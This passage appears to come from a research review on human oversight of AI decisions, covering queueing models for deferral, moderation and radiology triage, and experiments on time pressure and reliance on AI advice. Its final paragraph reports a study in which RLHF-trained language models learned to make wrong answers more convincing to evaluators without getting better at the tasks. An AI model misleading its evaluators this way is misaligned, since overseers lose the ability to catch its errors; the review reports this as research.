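In the previous section, adding a third reviewer to a two-person team nearly eliminated the wait. If reviewers stop early whenever the queue is short, the extra person shortens waits and adds idle time but doesn't improve the checks. The team might need a minimum set of checks for each case as well as more people. Kremer and de Véricourt list "task completion bias" among their paper's keywords. A preference for finishing tasks would explain why people close a case early even when nobody is waiting.

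The result also casts doubt on models in which reviewers adjust perfectly to congestion, such as Bartolucci and Vivo's checking threshold. It is uncertain how far the result applies to workplaces, where a supervisor watching the backlog or an hourly target could make people hurry more than these laboratory participants did.

### When attention is costly

Reviewers can also save effort by thinking less hard in the time they have. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much information to take in, given the mental effort it requires. That effort is proportional to the uncertainty removed, and λ is the effort per unit of uncertainty removed, relative to the value of a correct decision. Time pressure and multitasking raise λ.

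Take a moderator who removes harmful posts, and let μ be the probability that a post is harmful before anyone reads it. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the moderator reads the post only when

$$\frac{1}{e^{1/\lambda}+1} < \mu < \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}$$

Outside this range, one answer is already so likely that reading isn't worth the effort. Inside it, the moderator reads until the chance of being right reaches the upper limit, then decides.

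The model then adds a machine that examines part of the evidence without any mental effort from the moderator. In the main version, the machine's assessment is never wrong but may be incomplete. If it finds a post harmless, the post needs no further review. Otherwise, the probability of harm rises from μ to μ⁺, and the moderator decides whether to read on.

Suppose 20% of posts are harmful, and the machine clears 60% of all posts for certain. Half of the remaining 40% are harmful. The formulas in Boyacı and colleagues' proofs then give these results for an unhurried moderator (λ = 0.34) and a hurried one (λ = 0.91):

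| Moderator | Correct decisions | Harmless posts removed (of all posts) | Harmful posts left up (of all posts) | Information taken in, bits per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, alone | 95% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.44 |
| Unhurried, with machine | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.29 |
| Hurried, alone | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Hurried, with machine | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.08 |

Accurate help from the machine reduces the unhurried moderator's effort but makes the hurried moderator think more. Working alone, the hurried moderator reads nothing and leaves every post up, which is right 80% of the time. With the machine, there are 40% of posts for which leaving them up is right only half the time, and those are worth reading. In this example, effort rises for any moderator who would be right less than about 88% of the time alone.

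False alarms rise for both moderators, including the hurried one, who previously removed no posts and so never removed a harmless one. Overall accuracy still improves. Boyacı and colleagues prove that it never falls, because the added information takes no effort to get and a moderator can ignore it. They prove the same for a weaker signal, which moves the moderator's belief only part of the way, but in that case misses can rise as well as false alarms.

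A team that reports a higher mental workload after getting a good filter may therefore be reviewing better, so workload ratings alone are not enough to judge an AI tool. But the model doesn't cover an AI that confidently clears harmful posts. It also doesn't cover reviewers who trust the AI too much, because the moderator in the model always knows exactly how much to trust the AI's input.

### The trouble with fixed thresholds

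Most organisations can't show every case to a person. According to Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is about four million posts per reviewer per month, so software has to choose which posts the reviewers see.

A typical system estimates how harmful each post is and uses two fixed thresholds. It removes posts above the upper one, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. If the estimates are equally uncertain for all kinds of post, and their errors follow a bell curve, it makes sense to concentrate human review on the middle, where the software is most likely to be wrong about whether to remove a post.

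Estimates are rarely equally uncertain, though. Suppose there are two types of post, and software can't tell the harmful posts from the good ones within either type. Half of the first type do 1 unit of harm an hour and half do 1 unit of good, so this type is exactly on the borderline between keeping and removing. Of the second type, nine in ten do 5 units of good an hour and one in ten does 25 units of harm. The second type does 2 units of good an hour on average, so the software keeps it. Yet keeping all of the second type allows 2.5 units of avoidable harm an hour per post, compared with 0.5 for the first. A reviewer's time is therefore worth five times as much on the second type, even though it doesn't look borderline.

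Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the number of posts waiting for review. On a busy day, so many posts fall between the thresholds that reviewers get to some only after most of their viewers have seen them. Reviewers sit idle on quiet days while the software makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds.

Research on learning to defer trains AI systems to decide when to hand a case to a person. *Operating Imperfect AI* criticises much of this research for assuming a fixed price for each human answer. That assumption suits crowdsourcing, where an organisation pays per task and can buy more answers. A hospital department or a fraud team has a fixed number of people, so another case mainly delays all the others.

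### Weighing harm against delay

Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed thresholds with a rule that compares the harm of leaving a post unreviewed with the delay that reviewing it would cause. In the simplest version, the software is given the distribution of harm within each type of post from the start.

For each type of post, it first calculates the expected harm per hour of keeping a post up and the expected loss per hour of removing it, since some posts are worth having. If no person reviews the post, the software chooses the smaller loss, which is 0.5 per hour for the first type above and 2.5 for the second. It then multiplies this by the number of hours the post would stay in view. Over ten hours, the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed is 5 for the first type and 25 for the second.

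For the cost of delay, the rule uses a simple stand-in, the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A post goes to a person if

$$w\,\ell\,\min\left(E[c^+],\,E[(-c)^+]\right) > Q$$

Here c is the harm a post does per hour (negative if it does good), and the superscript plus means negative values count as zero. ℓ is the number of hours in view, Q is the number of posts waiting, and w is a weight that converts harm into queue length. If w is 1, the rule sends a post of the first type to a person only if fewer than 5 posts of that type are waiting, and a post of the second type only if fewer than 25 of that type are.

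When a reviewer becomes free, they get a post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

The rule doesn't require a forecast of arrivals or staffing. When a reviewer goes home, the queue grows and the software becomes more selective about which posts it adds. Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how far the rule can fall short of a benchmark with the same changing human capacity. This limit grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view, so if that time became a hundred times longer, the limit would rise tenfold. The shortfall from relying only on software, or only on people, could rise a hundredfold.

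In practice, the software has to estimate how harmful each type of post is, and it learns this only from the posts that people review. If it wrongly treats a type as harmless and stops sending it for review, it gets no evidence of the mistake. A later version of the rule therefore sends some posts to a person mainly to improve these estimates. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one may be there at a time, so that they don't use up the team's capacity.

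### A threshold that moves with the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a language model that answers questions. The system gives each answer a confidence level, for instance by generating several answers and counting how many agree. It then either releases the answer or sends the question to experts.

Let h be the share of answers at a given confidence level that are correct, and c_e the cost of releasing a wrong one. M(b) is the cost of sending one more question when b are already waiting, which includes the expert's time and the expected delay to later questions. The best policy defers when

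$$c_e(1-h) > M(b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad h < 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100, and a deferral carries a loss of 5 when the queue is empty and 20 when ten questions are waiting. If the AI is 90% reliable on an answer, the expected loss from error is 100 × 0.10 = 10. This is more than 5, so an expert reviews the answer if the queue is empty. It is less than 20, so the system releases the answer unreviewed if ten questions are waiting. The reliability below which an expert reviews an answer therefore falls from 95% to 80% as the queue grows from empty to ten questions.

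The deferral cost rises with the length of the queue because an extra question lengthens the time until the whole queue clears. If no more questions arrived, clearing a queue of b questions would cost c_hold × b(b+1)/(2μ), where c_hold is the cost of keeping one question waiting for one period and μ is the chance that the experts finish one in that period. Adding one question would increase that cost by c_hold(b+1)/μ, which is eleven times as much with ten waiting as with none. A review fee of 3.5 and a waiting cost of 1.5 per question over the length of an average review would give the 5 and 20 in the example. New arrivals would raise both figures because they would have to wait too.

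The system has to learn h from the experts' answers. Saketos and colleagues have it use the lowest reliability still plausible given the reviews so far. That value starts at zero, so the system defers often early on. If it used its best estimate instead, a few lucky answers could make it stop deferring, and it would never get the reviews needed to correct that estimate.

In a simulation with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could clear each question before the next one came, but a large difference when they were slower. This suggests that a team with plenty of spare capacity gains little from a moving threshold.

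*Operating Imperfect AI* also allows for changes in an AI system's reliability, for example when fraudsters switch methods. Its optimal rule sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, but more when the AI gets worse, even though this lengthens the queue. Retraining the AI can take hours or weeks, and the extra human review reduces some of the risk in the meantime. For some combinations of high arrival rates and low AI reliability, no rule can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

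### Who gets a reviewer

Under a moving threshold, two people with identical cases can get different treatment only because they apply at different times. An expert reads the file of the person who applies at nine in the morning, when the queue is empty, while the person who applies at eleven, when the queue is longer, gets the AI's answer, which has a 10% chance of being wrong.

Randomness of this kind may be tolerable if everyone runs the same risk, but busy hours affect some people more than others. People who can apply only after work may always face a long queue, as may speakers of a language for which the company has few reviewers. Such a group would get less human review month after month, even though the software never used the group's identity. Saketos and colleagues' formula includes waiting, reviews and errors, but not which people the errors affect.

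Fixed thresholds don't solve this, because they send both applicants to a person but the second one waits longer, and a late review may be worth little. A fair comparison has to include waiting times as well as who gets a review. For each group, an organisation could compare the share of cases a person reviewed, the delay, and the error rate in a sample of the unreviewed cases.

Accountability also suffers because an organisation that tells the public "a person checks every decision below 95% confidence" would break that promise at eleven o'clock. To explain later why nobody read a case, it would need to have recorded the backlog, the threshold at that moment, and the penalties used to set the threshold. Those penalties, 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for an extra case in an empty queue, are policy choices, but a data scientist may have made them while setting up the software.

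The standard can also drop without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose a manager cuts staff, and the usual queue grows from zero to ten cases. The system used to release answers unread only if their risk of error was at most 5%, and now it releases them at up to 20%. To prevent this, a written policy could set a minimum reliability below which the system must hold a case for review, however long the queue is. Saketos and colleagues' model has no such minimum, so when its queue is full, it releases every new answer, including those that are probably wrong. By contrast, Besanson's design for AI agents refuses an action if no reviewer responds in time.

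### Workload limits for each reviewer

Other models limit the number of cases each person gets. According to Saketos and colleagues, Alves and colleagues (2024) assign cases to several experts, each with their own limit, using advance estimates of each expert's errors.

Suppose a team has 50 hard and 50 easy cases. A senior reviewer gets 5% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones wrong, and a junior reviewer gets 20% and 4% wrong. If the senior reviewer takes every case, the expected number of errors is 3.5. If each reviewer can take only 50 cases, the best assignment gives the senior reviewer all the hard cases and the junior reviewer all the easy ones, which leads to 4.5 expected errors. Splitting both kinds equally leads to 7.75. The limit therefore adds one expected error if the software makes the best assignment, and more than four if it splits the cases equally.

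In this calculation the workload limit can only do harm, because the model assumes that the senior reviewer is as accurate on the hundredth case as on the first. A limit protects accuracy only if reviewers become less accurate as they take on more cases, and a model with fixed error rates leaves this out. Such a model can show how to work within a given limit, but it can't be used to decide what the limit should be.

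### When AI changes the order of the queue

AI can also set the order in which people review cases. *When AI Is Not Enough*, by Cai and Zychlinski, models a radiology department in which AI sorts scans into two queues, suspected positive and suspected negative. Radiologists review both and make the final diagnosis. Many hospitals use such systems to alert radiologists to suspected positives first.

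Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show the disease and an AI correctly classifies 90% of both ill and healthy patients. The suspected-positive queue gets 180 scans, half of them from ill patients. The other queue gets 820, including 10 from ill patients whom the AI wrongly ranked low.

In the previous section, a single reviewer received 14 cases an hour and spent 4 minutes on each, and cases waited 56 minutes on average. If suspected positives go first, the standard formula for priority queues gives them an average wait of about 4.5 minutes, while the other cases wait an average of 67 minutes. The overall average is still 56 minutes because changing the order doesn't give the reviewer any more time.

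Most ill patients wait much less, and their average wait drops to about 11 minutes. But the 10 whom the AI ranked low wait 11 minutes longer than they would have without AI, and 15 times as long as the other ill patients. Scans ranked low wait even longer if the AI flags too many others. If it flagged half the scans, those ranked low would wait 105 minutes.

Cai and Zychlinski instead score each queue and serve the one with the higher score. The score builds on a classic rule that multiplies the penalty assigned to waiting by the speed of service and divides by the rate at which people give up and leave. They add the AI's error rates, how common the disease is, and the value of catching each kind of AI mistake. The suspected-negative queue can then come first if finding the ill patients in it is valuable enough. When a disease becomes more common, a larger share of that queue is ill. In the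 example above, doubling the number of ill patients raises the share from 1.2% to 2.7%. In simulations, their policy did better than a widely used benchmark, especially when the AI was moderately accurate.

They also offer a version that caps the average wait for patients who are actually ill and for those who are healthy. This is harder to apply than a limit on each queue, because nobody knows who is ill until a radiologist has looked, so the department has to estimate these waits from the AI's known error rates. Another remedy is to handle cases separately when the AI is unsure. Cai and Zychlinski cite a 1961 paper by Van der Zee and Theil that proposed a separate class for customers likely to have been put in the wrong one.

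The model represents anchoring as lost time. Radiologists take longer to correct a wrong AI diagnosis than to confirm a right one, because they have to re-examine it and document the change. This extra time can change which queue should go first, and in extreme cases a department would do better without AI triage. But anchoring can also lead a radiologist to accept the wrong diagnosis, so an ill patient ranked low may wait a long time and then have their scan read by a less suspicious radiologist.

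### If the reviewer can be wrong

Models of how long to spend on a case allow for human error. In Alizamir and colleagues' model, tests can mislead, and in Boyacı and colleagues' model, the moderator sometimes stops reading too soon. Most models of which cases to send to a person assume that the reviewer makes no errors. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts "always provide the correct answer". Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers see a post's true harm, which they call a "model assumption". Neither paper models a reviewer who tires. *Operating Imperfect AI* also assumes that reviewers are correct, but it acknowledges that they can tire.

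*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* criticises existing methods for treating human experts as "static oracles". It uses a curve from mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of positive cases they catch, falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, so the share they miss rises by more than half, from 22% to 34%.

Such figures change the value of a deferral, because review prevents only the errors that the reviewer catches. In Saketos and colleagues' rule, a case on which the AI is 90% reliable had an expected error cost of 10. A reviewer who catches 78% of errors removes 7.8 of that, and one who catches 66% removes 6.6. When a deferral costs 7, the case is worth reviewing at the start of the session but not at the end. False alarms would reduce the benefit further.

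Each case also makes the reviewer slightly worse at the ones that follow. If recall falls linearly, each extra case lowers it by 0.12 percentage points. With 50 similar cases left, this adds 0.6 to the penalty for deferring a case, compared with 5 for an empty queue and 20 for a long one. By these numbers, fatigue matters less than congestion, but a rule that ignores fatigue will send somewhat too many cases to people, especially early in a shift. The numbers come from people reading films, and reviewers who see the AI's answer first may miss more.

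Another problem arises if the AI system learns from its reviewers. Suppose the reviewers anchor on the AI's answers and miss half of its errors. Answers that are 90% reliable then look 95% reliable in the data. The expected error cost appears to be 5 instead of 10, which no longer exceeds the cost of a deferral even when the queue is empty. After enough reviews, the system stops sending these answers for review. It then collects no new data at that confidence level, so only a separate check could reveal the mistake, such as planted errors or a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

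## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on AI

Checking an AI's answer takes time, so people in a hurry might accept more answers. That raises the miss rate if some of the extra answers they accept are wrong. It could also improve decisions if the AI is usually right and people tend to second-guess it. Experiments can separate the two effects because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

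### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Before a laboratory runs certain genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because the tests can miss mutations if the share is too low. Counting cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who do this work, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the share in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, so its mistakes were real ones. It was very accurate on about half of the images and well off on the rest.

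The AI improved accuracy overall. Working alone, participants were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown raised the average error less when participants had the AI, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

To measure the harm the AI did, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgments (about 7%), a participant who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI turned a wrong judgment into a right one. The number of harmful cases was the same with the countdown as without it, at 19 out of 280 each.

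The 7% is a share of all AI-aided judgments, including those on which the AI was right, so the chance of being misled by a wrong answer must be higher. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, because people's estimates of the same image vary from one day to the next. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment did not measure this variation.

Errors in the harmful cases averaged 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. Their conclusion about severity rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so much from case to case that a gap this large would occur by chance in nearly one comparison in five.

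### How to measure reliance

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the AI, whether or not it was right. With I for a participant's own estimate, A for the AI's and F for the final one,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. For example, a pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 10/(10+10) = 0.5, because the final answer is 10 points from each estimate. If the true share is 20%, this also counts as an overturned judgment, because the pathologist moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side.

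Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If the countdown had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). The shift is small, however, and would move the final answer of the pathologist in the example from 29.6% to 30.8%.

The measure also ignores direction, which is a flaw. If the same pathologist had moved away from the AI, from 20% to 10%, the formula would still give 10/(30+10) = 0.25. Estimates that vary for any reason therefore raise the score, and people's estimates probably vary more when they have ten seconds. A second analysis estimated how much weight participants gave each source in their final answers. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the first result, but unsteady first estimates could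 shift the weights in the same direction.

Participants with more years of experience relied less on the AI. Their confidence was a poor guide to the effect of the countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives average confidence ratings of 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, while reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. (The number of judgments is the same, 560, so this looks like another analysis of the same experiment and not a replication.)

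### When the advice comes first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to work out which medicine fitted best. The task required logic but no medical knowledge. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then change it.

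The time pressure came from a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero. It appeared next to a clock that timed the whole shift. Participants under time pressure felt late, but they could take as long as they liked on any one alien.

In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first followed 51% of flawed recommendations without timers and 56% with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who began without timers sped up in their first timed shift and kept up the faster pace when the timers were removed.

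For the second experiment, with 316 new participants, they therefore gave each person a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without any. Accuracy in this table includes half marks for a second-best medicine:

| Help from the AI | Timers | Time per alien | Accuracy | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 seconds | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 seconds | 51% | – |
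| Advice first | No | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

When the advice came first, participants under time pressure followed 59% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 41% for those without it, and this time the difference was significant (p = 0.008). The difference was smaller among participants who had to answer before seeing the advice. Swaroop and colleagues call following a flawed recommendation overreliance, but half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that worked, so the percentages do not purely measure missed errors.

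Accuracy fell by only three points, partly because just four recommendations in ten were flawed. People without help lost fifteen points under the timers. The AI therefore helped people more when they were hurried, even though they used it less critically.

Reviewers who work faster also let more errors through in a shift. At the average pace in the table, a participant who sees the advice first handles about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. They follow roughly 3 flawed recommendations without timers and 7 with them. A manager who looks at output would see a large gain, since correct answers rise from about 12 to about 22. Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra errors depends on how a missed error affects the person concerned.

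### Habits that outlast the pressure

The carry-over in the first experiment matters for any workplace that speeds people up during a busy spell and expects them to slow down afterwards. Practice could also explain the result, since people knew the puzzle better in the later shifts. The second experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. Participants who never saw a timer also had 20 minutes of practice, yet those who saw the advice first averaged 76 seconds per alien, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed shifts of the first experiment. They also followed less of the flawed advice, 41% instead of 51%. However, the experiments differed in other ways, such as the length of the shifts, and neither shows whether the habit would last until the next day.

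Some people followed bad advice much more readily than others, and this difference persisted. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could use the first half of a person's session to predict whether that person would be among the more reliant half of participants later. Personality questionnaires were poor predictors of this.

### Whether more time loosens the anchor

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fixed the time people spent on each case. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, from facts such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. To encourage anchoring, they told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate. Each worker judged 36 students while seeing the AI's predictions. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The time stayed the same within each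 block of nine students.

To test anchoring, the researchers took eight cases that the AI had answered correctly and reversed its answers. Participants disagreed with the reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The upward trend was statistically significant, but plausible slopes ranged from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. More time had therefore made them better at telling planted errors from ordinary answers, not just more likely to disagree with any answer. If all the ordinary answers are treated as correct, d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from about 1.2 to 1.7. But seven of the ordinary answers were genuine mistakes, since Rastogi and colleagues report that 58.3% of the answers participants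 saw, or 21 of the 36, were right, and only eight errors were planted. Extra time had no visible effect on how participants handled the genuine mistakes. Participants had the knowledge to get the planted-error cases right, while the cases the AI genuinely got wrong were probably hard for everybody.

The same paper gives a formula that shows when extra time pays. Let p be the share of AI answers that are right, a_r the share of right answers that people accept, and a_w the share of wrong answers they accept. Then the accuracy of the person and the AI together is

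$$p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 90% of its right answers, joint accuracy rises from 77% to 83% when they reject 67% of its wrong answers instead of 48%. The gain disappears if the extra time also makes people doubt right answers, so that they accept only 82% of them. When the AI is more accurate, a smaller drop in acceptance cancels the gain, and at 95% accuracy a drop from 90% to 89% is enough.

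### Giving the extra time to doubtful answers

That arithmetic suggests spending the time where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues prove that this is the best policy if extra time helps on the AI's low-confidence answers and hurts on its high-confidence ones. They tested the policy in a second experiment with 479 participants. This time the AI had seven of the ten facts about each student, so people had information that it lacked. The AI had low confidence on half of the 40 cases.

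One group got 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for cases where it was high. Another group got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". Two comparison groups had the same average time, one with a constant time and one with times assigned at random. A fifth group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds for every case.

| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
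|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was about the same under every policy, and no better than that of people working alone. Allocating time by confidence had almost no effect by itself, even on the wrong answers it was meant to catch. When participants could also see the AI's confidence, they got 43.8% of those cases right, significantly more than in the other AI groups. No group saw the confidence without the matching time policy, so showing the confidence may explain the entire improvement.

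In the right-hand column, people working alone and people in the group with time by confidence both had 25 seconds for these cases. Those who saw the AI's wrong answer were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who didn't see it. In the first experiment, going from 10 to 25 seconds had raised the rejection of planted errors by 19 points. Here, seeing a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 24 points, even though people had 25 seconds to think.

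The group whose time depended on the AI's confidence also accepted fewer of the high-confidence answers, 84% compared with about 88% in the two comparison groups. Rastogi and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people had only 10 seconds to consider those answers. They suggest that people thought the AI was worse than it was because they always got more time when its answers were weak. A review team that slows reviewers down only on doubtful cases could also make them underrate the AI if it doesn't explain why.

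### When hurried people follow the AI less

Other experiments found no increase in reliance, or found that people followed the AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants first gave their own answer to a spatial puzzle or estimated how many objects they saw. They then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task.

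*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) also goes against the idea that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered performance whether or not people had an aid. If people had compensated for the lost time by relying more on the highly reliable aid, their performance should have dropped less. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure lowered performance only for those without an aid. In most conditions, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone.

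That last finding is common with very reliable automation because people override it too often, so time pressure can help. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than it did, but under time pressure they complied with the aid and matched or beat its performance.

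This is a poor argument for rushing reviewers. People who simply follow the AI do no better than the AI alone, and an organisation that wants that result doesn't need reviewers. Reviewers are there to catch the cases the AI gets wrong, but a score averaged over all cases mostly reflects the ones it gets right.

### People who take longer by choice

In all the experiments so far, the researchers decided who would be under time pressure. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, let people take as long as they liked and varied how much the decision seemed to matter. Fifty-two online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. For one group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at stake. For the other, it was life-threatening and participants stood to lose £4.50.

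The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI but was no more accurate and accepted more of its wrong answers. Johnson then looked only at cases where the participant's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. With low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. A decision time one standard deviation above the average was associated with three times the odds of resisting wrong advice and 42% lower odds of accepting correct advice.

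With high stakes, extra deliberation no longer made participants more likely to resist wrong advice. The threefold odds are multiplied by 0.32, which leaves a ratio of about 1, so the estimates are consistent with deliberation time making no difference. Johnson goes further and describes these participants as deferring to wrong advice more as they took longer. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgment may hand over responsibility when a mistake would be serious, but the experiment didn't test this.

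Because nobody assigned the decision times, causation may run the other way, as it can in workplace records. A person confused by an image may waver for a long time and then accept the AI's advice. The result therefore doesn't contradict Rastogi and colleagues, who assigned the times at random.

### Why the results differ

The timing of the advice accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Which answer came first | Effect of less time |
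|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | The AI's | People accepted more wrong answers |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | The AI's | No significant change |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | The AI's | People followed more flawed advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | The person's | A small rise in flawed advice followed |
| Cao and colleagues, less time to reconsider | The person's | People followed the AI less |
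| Cao and colleagues, less time for the first answer | The person's | Depended on the task |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The person's, two weeks earlier | Slightly more reliance, no more overturned judgments |

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, propose that people under time pressure stay near whichever answer came first. Psychologists have long described anchoring as starting from the first answer and adjusting it step by step until the result seems plausible. Someone who runs out of time stops adjusting early and ends up too close to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

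This explanation fits Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment and Cao and colleagues' result on final decision time. It fits Swaroop and colleagues' results less well, because their participants followed slightly more flawed advice under time pressure even after giving their own answer. But those participants had to hurry over both parts, and a rushed first answer may be a weak anchor. A direct test would separately vary the order of the answers and the time for each part within one task, and none of these experiments did all of that.

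A second explanation is that people sensibly rely more on the AI when their own judgment gets worse. The pathologists' figures allow a rough check. If two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors, the most accurate average weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance. The countdown raised the pathologists' unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, which is about 27% more variance. A person who was right to give the AI a weight of 0.48 before should then give it 0.54, the figure that Rosbach and colleagues observed. The exact match is luck, since their reliance score isn't quite a weight, but the calculation shows that a rise of this size need not be a bias. Reviewers who behave this way get better answers on average, but at their busiest they also become less independent of the system they are supposed to check.

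Third, hurried people may skip the checking. In the alien task, verifying a recommendation means tracing it through the rules, and someone short of time might look only at the AI's explanation. The shorter times per alien are consistent with this, but Swaroop and colleagues didn't record which rules people read, so it remains untested here. Whether people skip checks matters in practice because required checks would help people who skip steps but not people who look at everything and then adjust too little.

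*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust", and uses it to validate a new measure of reliance. Programmers have either one hour or four to build a web application using any AI tools they like. If the measure is valid, those with one hour should score higher. The assumption that time pressure increases reliance is plausible for people who can decide how much of a job to hand over, but less secure for reviewers, who have to decide whether a finished answer is wrong.

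### From seconds in a laboratory to hours of review

Most of the participants were volunteers from the internet doing tasks they had learned that day. Exceptions include the pathologists and the 35 doctors and other medical providers in an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, who had limited time to decide whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. These providers made more correct decisions with AI recommendations and a summary of the patient's data than with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The experiment shows that experts in a hurry can benefit from imperfect advice, but it can't show what more time would have done, because everyone was under time pressure. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view.

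The laboratory versions of time pressure are also unlike a backlog. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because of the number of specimens, and not because a clock is running on each one. With a backlog, people can choose to take longer over a hard case and make up the time on easy ones, which a ten-second limit for every image rules out. A countdown may therefore exaggerate the harm on hard cases. It could also understate the harm of a whole day's pressure, since these sessions lasted well under an hour. (Experiments on longer runs of approvals are the subject of the next section.)

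The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than in most review work, giving flawed advice on 40% of the aliens and a wrong answer on 30% of Johnson's images. People who meet an error every few minutes have a reason to stay suspicious. Where only one output in a hundred is wrong, reviewers might check less to begin with, so time pressure would reduce their checking by less, or they might stop checking altogether as soon as they are busy. We can't tell from these experiments which would happen.

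The AI systems in these experiments also had no tendency to make their mistakes look convincing. An older experiment with language models suggests that this matters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a reading question or a programming task was correct. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

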